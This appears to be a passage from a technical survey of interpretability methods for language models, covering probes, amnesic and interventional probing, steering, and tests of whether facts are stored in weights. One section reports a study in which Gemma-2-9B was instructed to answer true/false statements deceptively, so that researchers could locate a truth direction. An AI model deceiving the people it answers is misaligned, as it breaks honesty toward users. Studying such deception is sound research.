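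Faithfulness is also hard to test when language models explain their answers in plain language. One common test inserts words into the input. If the answer changes and the model's explanation does not mention the inserted words, the explanation is counted as unfaithful. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests measure self-consistency, because they compare outputs with other outputs and do not examine the process that produced them. A model could pass while using entirely different internal processes for its answers and its explanations.

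Parcalabescu and Frank compared several of these tests on 11 open language models and five tasks, and the tests gave different results for the same models and data. They also introduced a measure that compares how much each input token contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. They describe it as a small step towards measuring faithfulness, but still classify it as a measure of self-consistency.

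The problem was still open in 2026. In a thesis that includes a framework for checking whether faithfulness metrics for step-by-step reasoning are reliable, Sun argues that no single metric is enough for all tasks and applications. Jacovi and Goldberg had proposed giving up the search for perfectly faithful explanations, since any simplification will differ from the model somewhere. They recommended measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or groups of inputs.

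Probing avoids part of this difficulty because its claim is narrower. Annotators can usually establish whether "superb" is an adjective, so there is a correct answer to compare with the probe's. No one can supply a correct answer in advance for the reasoning of a large network. Jacovi and Goldberg note that if people already understood that reasoning, they would not need the explanation.

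## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A model uses a property if removing or altering that property in its representations changes its output. Probe accuracy alone cannot show this. Some researchers have therefore trained models on tasks where a property was no help, to see whether probes would still find it. Others have altered the representations of already trained models and measured the effect on the output.

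### Probing for a property that cannot help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied natural language inference, one of the tasks on which Conneau and colleagues had trained their encoders. From MultiNLI, a collection of about 393,000 training pairs, they selected the roughly 70,000 pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense does not vary here, so it cannot help a model with the task. They made two similar selections, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally large samples of the full collection, where the property varied and might have helped.

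They then froze the models and trained probes on the tense and number tasks of Conneau and colleagues, where guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. The table shows probe accuracy in per cent for an LSTM encoder that averages its vectors over the sentence.

| Property | Varied in the model's training data | Constant in the model's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
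| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Across all four kinds of encoder, the largest difference was 2.6 points. The automatic rules for sorting sentences agreed with the benchmark's labels only 88 to 89 per cent of the time, so the selections were not perfectly uniform. But a few present-tense sentences are unlikely to explain the almost identical results.

Most of the information came from the pretrained static word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead and trained on the full collection, tense accuracy for the same encoder fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. In smaller samples, also with random word vectors, accuracy was 63.8 per cent where tense varied and 63.1 per cent where it did not. The sentence vectors therefore held some information about tense even without pretrained word vectors, and whether tense could help with the task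 made little difference.

An artificial task gave the same result under tighter control. The model had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c did not affect the answer, but probes could still detect it with accuracy well above chance. Probes were less accurate on smaller networks, although these networks solved the main task equally well. Spare capacity may therefore be one reason why models retain irrelevant information.

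In these experiments, probes do about equally well whether or not the model could have benefited from the property being probed, so their accuracy does not help to tell the two kinds of model apart. This does not show that ordinary inference models ignore tense.

### Changing a representation along the probe's gradient

An earlier experiment found a case in which the information did matter. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how an LSTM language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the model should give "suggests" a higher probability than "suggest". This is harder when a noun that differs from the subject in grammatical number comes between the subject and the verb.

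They trained probes to predict the verb's number from the model's internal states. On the upper layer's hidden state, the probes averaged 90 per cent accuracy for sentences in which the model preferred the correct verb and 62 per cent for sentences in which it did not. The difference was already present at the subject, so Giulianelli and colleagues intervened there:

1. They ran the model up to the subject and stopped it.
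2. They let the probes predict the verb's number from the hidden state and memory cell of each layer.
3. They computed how each coordinate affected the probes' error and moved the vectors a small step towards the correct answer.
4. They let the model process the rest of the sentence from the altered vectors.

For a logistic-regression probe, the change in the vector is the step size times the error times the weights. The earlier plural probe, with weights w = (2, −1) and bias −0.5, gives the vector (1.2, 0.4) for "boats" a plural probability of 0.82, so the error is 0.18. A step size of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.18 × (2, −1), or about (0.18, −0.09), to the vector, and the probability rises to about 0.88. Unlike a training step, this changes the vector and keeps the weights fixed.

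In the sentence about the estimate, the model at first scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests". The intervention lowered the score for "suggest" from −5.70 to −6.44 and barely changed the score for "suggests", from −5.75 to −5.69. Over the whole test, accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on natural sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on nonsense variants with the same grammar. The first gain is only three more correct answers out of 41. The second is 18 more out of 369, which is better evidence.

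The procedure uses the correct answer, so it does not show that the model can correct itself. But Giulianelli and colleagues edited the vectors several words before the verb, and the effect lasted. Probes on later states also became more accurate, including those on the LSTM's gates, which they had not edited directly. They report no comparison with equally large random changes, though there is no reason to expect such changes to favour the correct verb.

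### Amnesic probing, step by step

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information instead of correcting it. They reasoned that if a model needs a property to predict words, its predictions should get worse once the property is gone. The method works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the representations.
2. Remove the direction w that the probe relies on, by multiplying every vector by the matrix P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw), where I is the identity matrix.
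3. Train a new probe on the resulting vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new probe scores within one percentage point of always guessing the most common class.
4. Pass the final vectors to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.
5. Repeat the measurement after removing the same number of random directions.

The first three steps are called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. A probe's nullspace is the set of vectors for which its weights give a score of zero. A probe for more than two classes has one row of weights per class, and each round removes the directions of all these rows.

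For the plural probe with w = (2, −1), wᵀw is 4 + 1 = 5, and the matrix is

P = [1 − 4/5, 2/5; 2/5, 1 − 1/5] = [0.2, 0.4; 0.4, 0.8]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Multiplying the vector for "boats" gives

P(1.2, 0.4) = (0.24 + 0.16, 0.48 + 0.32) = (0.4, 0.8)

The weights now give 2 × 0.4 − 0.8 = 0, so the probe's score is just the bias, −0.5. The vector for "boat", (0.3, 0.9), becomes (0.42, 0.84), which also scores −0.5, so the probe can no longer distinguish the two words. A new probe could still try to separate singular from plural nouns by their position along the remaining line, where the second coordinate is twice the first. BERT's smaller version has vectors of 768 numbers, which leaves room for many more rounds.

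### What BERT lost

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of the smaller BERT. They first used sentences with no hidden words, so BERT only had to reproduce a word it had already received, which it did correctly about 94 per cent of the time. The table shows percentages, except for the number of directions.

| Property | Most common class | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
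|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entity type | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes can recover the start and end of phrases well, but removing either property slightly improved word prediction. So at this layer, BERT's output does not depend on the directions the probes use to find phrase boundaries. Parts of speech and entity types do matter, because removing them hurts word prediction much more than removing random directions does. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance for word prediction, but they tested only six properties, which is enough to detect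 only a strong correlation.

They also conclude that dependency labels are important, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Removing the labels means removing 738 of the vector's 768 directions, which destroys nearly everything in it. Removing 738 random directions lowers accuracy by 82 points, and targeting dependency labels lowers it by only 5 more.

In a second experiment, they hid each word from BERT, as in its pretraining, and had it guess the word from context. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered its accuracy from 57.0 to 33.3 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6 per cent. For dependency labels, accuracy was 4.7 per cent whether they removed the label information or random directions, so the test provided no evidence that BERT uses that information.

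Removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy much more on some words than on others. Accuracy fell from 78.0 to 4.3 per cent on conjunctions and from 82.3 to 16.6 on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9 to 34.3 on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Much of the difference is probably because there are few conjunctions and thousands of nouns, so knowing a missing word's part of speech narrows the candidates far more when it is a conjunction.

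### Incomplete and unselective removal

An ideal intervention would remove everything the representation contains about a property and nothing else. Elazar and colleagues call these two requirements completeness and selectivity. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different measure.

INLP removes only what a linear probe can find. When Elazar and colleagues used it to remove part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with no words hidden, probes on later layers recovered most of that information, with accuracy only about 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers received only the altered vectors and the unchanged vectors of BERT's special marker tokens, so the information had probably survived in a non-linear form that later layers made linear again.

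To test whether the removal was selective, they appended a 32-number code for the correct label to each altered vector and retrained BERT's output step. In the experiment without hidden words, prediction accuracy recovered to 97.3 per cent for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 73.8 per cent for dependency labels. Removing dependency labels must therefore have destroyed other useful information. Full recovery is less conclusive, because the retrained output step may use the label to make up for the loss of something else.

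In language modelling, nobody knows in advance which grammatical properties the model should need. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses an inference task whose answer depends on two known features: whether the new word is more general or more specific than the one it replaces, and whether the context allows a more general or a more specific replacement. For example, "She has a cat" implies that she has a pet, and "She has no pet" implies that she has no cat.

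They tested two RoBERTa models, successors to BERT, that were about 80 per cent accurate on this task. Probes could recover both features from the vector the models pass to their final classifier. Removing both features together raised accuracy by 0.3 points in one model and lowered it by 1.7 points in the other. Taken at face value, this would mean the models solve the task without using either of the features that determine the answer.

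Rozanova and colleagues then removed information about the answer itself. In the first model, a probe's accuracy at predicting the answer fell from 78.1 to 40.6 per cent, but the model's own accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. The test had therefore missed information that the model used. A purely linear classifier could not have stayed this accurate without linear information about the answer, so either the probes overlooked some of that information or the model read the answer in a non-linear form. The second model's accuracy fell by 16.5 points, though a probe was still right 57.9 per cent of the time.

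They attribute the failure to the size of the vectors. A feature with two or three classes takes up few directions, and removing equally few random directions has almost no effect, so the comparison with random removal is uninformative. Their alternative, mnestic probing, keeps only the directions that the probes found. In the plural example, this would leave "boats" with (0.8, −0.4), the part that amnesic probing removes. They report that the results fitted their expectations better and showed clearer differences between models.

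### Why removing one direction is not enough

Many researchers remove only the direction found by a single probe, rather than repeating the process as INLP does. *Refit the Probe* shows why the size of the resulting change in the output doesn't reveal whether the model needs the property the probe detects.

Suppose a representation stores a yes-or-no property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y exactly from the second coordinate. If the model uses only the first coordinate, its output no longer depends on y, even though the representation still contains it. The output stays the same if the model uses only the second coordinate, even though that output depends entirely on y.

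The paper tested this on small networks trained to track the parity of a sequence, the nesting depth of brackets, or the result of repeatedly rearranging three objects. Removing one direction and refitting the probe changed its accuracy by at most 2 percentage points in 58 of 60 cases. In one network trained on the bracket task, accuracy was 100 per cent before and after.

Refitting the probe after the removal tests whether the property is still there. If the new probe succeeds, the researcher needs to remove more. The paper does this with INLP and compares the result with removing equally many random directions. On parity and the rearrangement task, removing a single direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent, which made the representations look irrelevant. Removing the larger subspace eliminated between 78 and 98 per cent of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations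 of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces eliminated at most 4 per cent.

In larger pretrained networks fine-tuned on these tasks, removal lowered probe accuracy to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. In one small network trained on parity, removing 23 directions left a new probe with 51.4 per cent accuracy, close to chance, but the network still solved the task. It presumably used a form of the information that linear probes could not detect.

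### Where a property is readable and where it matters

The layer with the most accurate probe need not be the one where the information matters most. In the 12-layer model Pythia-160M, fine-tuned to track bracket depth, probes were most accurate after the last layer, at 98.8 per cent. But removing the probe's direction did the most damage four layers earlier, with a drop of 30 points. This comparison used single directions, so it measures how sensitive each layer is to that change and doesn't show where the model depends on the property.

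Elazar and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in BERT. When the words were hidden, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes could read that information accurately only towards the last layers. When the words were visible, the largest loss was 41 points, at layer 11. These results only partly fit the pipeline account of BERT, which would suggest that the early layers matter most for parts of speech. But that account rested mainly on the larger BERT, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

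The difference can also be between a model's representations of two kinds of input. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on both text and images. They found directions without probes, by subtracting the average representation of images from that of text, and removed the resulting direction while the model answered questions without images. In Chameleon-7B, this lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on a spatial navigation task and raised it by 5.6 points on logical expressions.

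Two other models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, have separate routes for understanding and generating images. Removing a single direction associated with image generation selectively harmed spatial reasoning in text. Probes could also recover spatial information from the understanding route, but removing directions there did not selectively harm spatial reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this information is entangled with general abilities. Their result therefore shows only that they found no way to remove it separately, not that the models do not use it.

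### A truth probe and the features behind it

A probe's direction can affect the output even though many of its components do not. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. The researchers instructed the model to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False". Using a method from Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024), they found a direction in layer 20 that separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

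They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of learned directions, or features:

h ≈ Σ fᵢ × dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength for the current input. This autoencoder had 16,384 features, only a few of them active at a time. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features once by alignment with the probe, |w · dᵢ|, and once by the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in fᵢ would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False".

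The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, and the overlap stayed between 11 and 14 per cent for lists of 16 to 200 features. This is far more than chance, which would give less than one shared feature in the top 100, but most of the features closest to the probe's direction were not among those the output was most sensitive to.

Tiwari and colleagues next removed groups of features by subtracting their contributions fᵢ × dᵢ from the vector. Removing 16 shared features changed 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. The model still always answered "True" or "False". When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, removing shared features changed 12.2 per cent of the answers, probe-only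 features 8.5 per cent and random features 1.0 per cent. The gap between shared and probe-only features was much smaller in this test.

Removing shared features did not make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent, with 86 answers changing from "True" to "False" and 4 changing the other way. This imbalance adds little evidence that the features are causal, although Tiwari and colleagues treat it as a sign that they are. The model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so if both answers were equally likely to change, about 80 of the 90 changes would go from "True" to "False" anyway.

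The paper's results show that the probe found something relevant, although its title could suggest otherwise. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 per cent of the answers, and removing just 16 features chosen by both alignment and strength changed 17.6 per cent. The probe's weights alone failed to identify the important features, because alignment does not show how active a feature is or whether later layers respond to it. By the reasoning in *Refit the Probe*, the 82 per cent of answers that stayed the same could still depend on information about truth elsewhere in the vector, unless a new probe fails after the removal.

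These results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder. The paper says that other models and settings may behave differently.

### Medical errors that steering did not correct

If a probe can detect an error, steering might correct it by adding a direction to the model's activations. Liu (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with medical exam questions in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. The study examined "overthinking", defined by behaviour as cases where the model answers a question correctly in at least six of ten attempts, but one of its long chains of reasoning ends in a wrong answer.

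A linear probe distinguished overthinking errors from other errors with 71.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.7 per cent for always choosing the more common type. The abstract describes the higher figure as balanced accuracy, which gives both types equal weight, but the detailed results put balanced accuracy at 62.3 per cent. The signal is statistically reliable but weak, and the probe found only about a third of the overthinking errors.

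Steering adds the same vector to the activations for every question, with a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + α × v

Liu tried 29 versions of the intervention, with different directions, layers and strengths, on 1,273 questions. None reliably improved accuracy. Steering specific to the type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). Steering along a direction common to all types of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The interventions still changed between 38 and 56 per cent of the answers in the conditions Liu examined in detail. The same software also steered the model's refusals, so a bug is unlikely to explain the result.

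Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The direction therefore matters to the model's answers, but it is not a separate error signal that someone can switch off. Liu found that it overlaps heavily with the general difference between correct and incorrect reasoning. The overlap may mean that the model stores the two together or that correct reasoning itself needs this direction, and the data fit both explanations.

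The probe also read the vector at a different point, the end of the finished response. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, a probe was only 54.4 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Much of the signal therefore arises during the reasoning, which may be too late for a fixed correction to help.

A small non-linear network, trained to move the activations of wrong answers towards those of correct ones, raised accuracy by 2.8 points. It corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct ones wrong. This suggests that the failure was due more to fixed linear steering than to the information itself, but the evidence is weak because the confidence interval for one of the linear methods includes a gain almost as large.

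The information was still useful outside the model. Liu trained another probe to predict whether an answer was correct, and kept only the 60 per cent of answers that this probe scored as most likely to be correct. Accuracy on those was 72.3 per cent, 5.5 points higher than on the full set.

### How close this comes to faithfulness

Interventions bring probing closer to testing faithfulness, because the model's behaviour can now show that a claim about it is wrong. The claim that BERT uses parts of speech to predict words would have failed if removing part-of-speech information had hurt its predictions no more than removing random directions.

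But most of these studies predict only that the output will change, or in which direction. The agreement condition that Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs proposed is stricter, because it requires an explanation to predict the size of the change. The results also don't rank properties by importance. Elazar and colleagues decline to say whether dependency labels matter more than parts of speech, because their method removed a different number of directions for each.

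The altered vectors may also be unlike any that the model computes in normal use. Removing 585 random directions lowered BERT's score by 38 points although it targeted no property, so some of the damage from a targeted removal may have the same cause. Checking that the output remains well formed, as Tiwari and colleagues did, rules out only the most obvious breakdowns. An intervention can even create an effect that is absent from normal processing. *Refit the Probe* cites work by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues (2024), who showed that changing a subspace can alter the output through a normally dormant pathway, as if the researcher had altered the intended feature.

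Even a clear effect on the model's predictions doesn't show which property in the removed directions caused it. For example, a word's grammatical role correlates with its position in the sentence. If a probe for grammatical roles partly relies on position, INLP also removes information about position, and the model's predictions may get worse for that reason.

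## What it means for a fact or an ability to be stored in the parameters

Removing a direction from a representation can show that a model uses some information, but not whether that information came from the prompt or the weights. Claims about a language model's knowledge depend on which of the two was the source.

### Parametric memory

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) used the term "parametric memory" for the weights of BART, a text generator with about 400 million parameters. It contrasted this with a non-parametric memory, an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages of about 100 words each. For every question, a retriever looks up the most relevant passages, and the generator reads them together with the question.

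An index is easier to inspect and correct than weights. Its owner can swap in a newer copy of Wikipedia or check which passages the system retrieved. An index can also make up for a smaller generator. On a set of TriviaQA quiz questions, the retrieval system scored 68.0 per cent, against 60.5 for a model with 11 billion parameters and no index.

The generator's weights still contribute when there is an index. On questions from another collection, the system was right 11.8 per cent of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer, although some of those passages may have held clues. In another test, Lewis and colleagues gave BART the words "The Sun" without any passages, and it completed the Hemingway title *The Sun Also Rises*.

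Some writers also count activations that a model saves and reuses as parametric memory. In the narrower sense used by Lewis and colleagues, these activations are not parametric memory, because the model computed them from a particular input.

### Facts and abilities

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). An ability, such as parsing, is a procedure that also works on inputs the model has never seen.

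*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes the difference between facts and abilities in terms of compression. The year a student hacking contest began does not follow from anything else, so a model has to store it separately. A limited set of rules can cover an unlimited number of sentences, so better training may fit the ability to parse them into fewer weights. The distinction is not sharp, because general knowledge narrows down many facts. For example, a university's founding year almost certainly lies between 1500 and today.

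Li tested this idea with 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which explained 91 per cent of the variation. Newer models did not do detectably better than older ones of the same size, whereas general capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months, according to work that Li cites. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted factual accuracy better than the number used per token.

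We would expect these results if each fact takes up space in the weights. But Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which makes the results more likely to show a regular relationship with size. Larger models have also often been trained on more text.

### The argument for the weights

The usual reason for saying that a model's knowledge and abilities are in its parameters has four steps:

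1. The model's weights do not change while researchers test it, so it learns nothing lasting from the test.
2. Before the test, training changed only the weights.
3. The result of the test depends on the input, the architecture, the weights and, if there is one, the probe.
4. Whatever the input, the architecture and the probe cannot account for must therefore come from the values that training gave the weights.

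The first step is true by definition for a frozen model, but it fails in studies that fine-tune a model on questions and answers before testing it. Even when the model is frozen, the probe learns from its own training data, so researchers have to keep the facts they test out of that data.

The second step is nearly true. Developers also build the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, from a large collection of text, so a common name may have its own token before training starts. But a list of tokens does not link "Dante" to "Florence". A chatbot may also have a search tool or hidden instructions, so the argument applies only to the model, not the whole product.

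The last two steps are the reason for comparing a model with an untrained copy. In some of Conneau and colleagues' tasks, probes did just as well on the untrained copy. But if a probe scores 97 on the trained model and 94 on the copy, training may still account for more than 3 points, because the trained model may represent the property in a different way that happens to give many of the same answers.

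Weights do nothing by themselves, and they would produce nonsense if loaded into a network with a different arrangement of layers. So saying that the parameters store a fact or an ability means that, with the architecture and the input held fixed, the model has it because of the values of its weights. This can be true even if no one could find a sentence or a parser written in the weights.

A more direct test is to change the training text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models with models of the same design trained on anonymised text. On factual questions without a supporting passage, the ordinary models scored 34.7 per cent with 1.7 billion parameters and 40.3 per cent with 3 billion, while the anonymised models scored 3.9 and 3.8 per cent. The anonymised models could still answer questions about a passage in the prompt, and their confidence predicted whether they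 were right better than the ordinary models' confidence did. Training can therefore keep most facts out of the weights without removing the ability to read. The test may exaggerate how separate the two are, since a model trained on anonymised text has little experience with the names in the questions.

*NanoKnow* (2026) provides weaker evidence of the same kind from nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining text is public. At every size, the models were more accurate on questions whose answers appear in that text than on other questions, though those questions may also be easier for other reasons.

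### Why the argument is stronger for facts

If a model completes "Dante was born in" with "Florence", the answer must have come from something other than the prompt, which does not contain that word. By contrast, the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" contains everything that someone who knows English needs to find the subject of "was".

The phrase "absent from the prompt" needs qualifying, because the information-theoretic argument of Pimentel and colleagues applies to facts as well as to grammar. Someone with a complete table of birthplaces could find Dante's from his name alone.

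Facts and abilities differ in what a probe can learn about them from its own training examples. A probe trained on parsed sentences can learn rules that also work on new sentences, so it may do part of the parsing itself. But a probe can't learn where Dante was born from a list of other people's birthplaces. If Dante is missing from its training data and it still identifies Florence, either the association came from the model or the probe made a lucky or educated guess.

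Storing an ability in the weights would mean storing a procedure, and a probe may have learned part of that procedure itself. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on small models to predict the scores that a much larger model gave to solutions of maths and science problems. The probes did far better than the small models did when prompted for a score. Li and colleagues conclude that small models contain information about quality that they fail to express. But the probes learned from the larger model's scores, so part of the ability to judge may lie in the probes. The probes typically had fewer than 100 training examples per score, which limits how much they could have learned.

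### LAMA and cloze queries

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known early test of factual knowledge in language models. By the paper's definition, a model knows a fact if it can fill the gap in a cloze query, such as "Dante was born in ___". The test is called the LAMA probe, for "language model analysis", but it is not a probing classifier. It uses the model's own predictions without any further training, so the answer can't come from a trained classifier.

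Petroni and colleagues wrote one template by hand for each relation in two of their sources and adapted existing sentences or questions for the other sources. Every answer is a single token, and every model ranks the same list of about 21,000 tokens. The score is the percentage of queries for which the correct token ranks first, averaged over relations. If a query has several correct answers, ranking another correct answer above the one being tested does not lower the model's score.

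| Source | Facts | Same answers for every subject | BERT-large | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE: places of birth and death, dates of birth | 5,527 | 4.4 | 10.5 | 7.6 |
| T-REx: 41 relations from Wikidata | 34,039 | 22.0 | 32.3 | 33.8 |
| ConceptNet: common sense | 11,458 | 4.8 | 19.2 | – |
| SQuAD: questions about Wikipedia | 305 | – | 17.4 | 37.5 |

The third column shows the best score a model could get by ignoring the subject and always giving the most frequent answer for the relation. For Google-RE and T-REx, the comparison system extracts facts from text. It received sentences known to state the facts and generous help with matching names. For SQuAD, the comparison system is a trained question-answering system that searches Wikipedia.

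BERT-large did best on relations that link each subject to a single object and each object to a single subject, such as countries and capitals, where it scored 74.5 per cent. It scored 24.3 per cent on relations where a subject can have many objects and an object can have many subjects. When its first choice was wrong, it often ranked the correct answer highly. On T-REx, the correct token was among its first ten choices in about 60 per cent of cases and among its first hundred in about 80 per cent. When predicting the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it ranked Rome just ahead of Florence, the correct answer.

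Petroni and colleagues argue that the score is a lower bound on the knowledge stored in a model, because another wording sometimes works better than their template. A wrong answer may therefore result from the wording of the query rather than from missing knowledge in the weights. In the template for religious affiliation, for example, the blank calls for an adjective such as "Christian", but the expected answer is the noun "Christianity".

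This argument covers only one kind of error, because a model can also be right without having stored the particular fact. On T-REx, answers that ignore the subject can score 22.0 per cent, about two thirds of BERT-large's score. Petroni and colleagues warn that BERT may have learned which words occur together without understanding the sentences. The score is a lower bound on how many correct answers one can get out of the model, but not on how many separate facts its weights hold.

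### Changing the query

Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, put completed examples of the same relation before the sentence to be completed. Rodmarton is an English village, but without examples BERT-large's top prediction for "Rodmarton is a ___" was "farmer", with a probability of 3.9 per cent. After "Nantmor is a village", its top prediction was "village", with 75.5 per cent. Ten examples with similar subjects raised the model's T-REx score from 32.5 to 44.8 per cent, slightly above the score from combining up to 40 paraphrases of each query.

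Adolphs and colleagues take this as a sign that language models contain more knowledge than earlier tests had found. The examples clarify what kind of answer is expected, and results improved most for ambiguous relations. But the Nantmor example also contains the correct answer, which BERT could have repeated. A random example about an airport is better evidence. It raised "town" and "village" to the top two places, though the ending of "Rodmarton" may also have helped.

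On Google-RE, ten similar examples lowered BERT's score from 10.5 to 7.0 per cent. Adolphs and colleagues suspect that BERT often guesses a birthplace from the sound of a name, such as Italy for someone with an Italian name, and that the examples interfere with these guesses. If so, some of the original score did not come from knowledge of the person.

### Closed-book question answering

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, tested their model, T5, with ordinary questions instead of gaps. T5 had to write out each answer without any supporting text. They compared this to a closed-book exam, for which a student has to memorise the material beforehand. The table shows scores in per cent for four sizes of T5.

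| Parameters | Natural Questions (web searches) | TriviaQA (quiz questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 25.9 | 29.1 |
| 770 million | 28.5 | 35.9 |
| 3 billion | 30.4 | 43.4 |
| 11 billion | 32.6 | 50.1 |
| 11 billion, with extra training | 34.8 | 60.5 |

For the last row, Roberts and colleagues continued pretraining the model on Wikipedia sentences with a name or date hidden. This raised its TriviaQA score by 10.4 points without adding parameters, so the number of parameters is not the only limit on what a model can answer.

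They fine-tuned T5 on questions and answers before each test, so the first step of the argument for the weights does not strictly hold. Accuracy on held-out questions usually levelled off within a few hundred of the 20,000 training steps, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly taught T5 how to respond, though it may also have taught some facts.

The automatic marking was too strict. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers to Natural Questions that the program had marked wrong and found that 62 per cent were actually wrong. Another 13 per cent differed from the expected answer only in phrasing, and 13 per cent were correct answers missing from the answer key. The remaining 11 per cent were answers to questions that nobody could answer without knowing their date or source. Correcting for these errors gave an estimated accuracy of 57.8 per cent.

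### Telling the weights from the prompt

If the prompt includes a relevant passage, a correct answer may come from either the passage or the parameters. Researchers have trained probes to tell which one the model used. Training these probes requires examples where the source of the answer is already known.

In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) created conflicts between a model's prompt and its weights. They recorded the model's own answer, for example that Elvis Presley was a citizen of the USA. They then put a false statement in the prompt, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", and asked again. "Japan" counted as an answer from the prompt and "the USA" as one from the weights. The model's original answer did not have to be true. They excluded cases such as "Princeton University Press is located in Princeton", where the answer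 can be guessed from the subject.

A linear probe then predicted the source from the model's activations. It was up to 87 per cent accurate on types of relation that were not in its training data, against 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was close to chance at the first token of the prompt, as expected, because the false statement could not yet have had any effect. It was highest at the words just before the answer, so the probe may partly have been detecting the answer the model was about to give.

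Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that testing models with conflicting sources confuses where an answer comes from with how a model resolves a contradiction. They therefore made only one source available at a time. For each Wikipedia passage, they tested whether the model could name a person or thing from it without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If not, they left the name in for the model to copy and deleted a different one. The model then completed a sentence such as "The [description] is called ...".

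On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a linear probe on a weighted mixture of layers identified the source with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Classifiers given only the text reached 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording accounts for part of the probe's performance but not most of it.

In this design, names from the weights are always familiar to the model and names from the prompt never are, so a probe could succeed by detecting familiarity. Boer and colleagues checked this with questions that the model could answer from either source. The probe classified 87 per cent of these answers as coming from the prompt, although all of them were familiar. This is evidence against the familiarity explanation, but nobody knows which source the model used for those answers.

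When Boer and colleagues paired known facts with irrelevant passages, the probe still attributed 92 per cent of the answers to the weights, which suggests that it detected more than the presence of a passage in the prompt. In a harder test, with unrelated passages that happened to contain the answer, the linear probe's score fell to 0.72 and that of a probe with a hidden layer fell to 0.54, so both rely partly on the presence of the answer's words. Neither study altered the activations, so neither shows that the model itself uses the signal the probes found.

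### Encoding and recall

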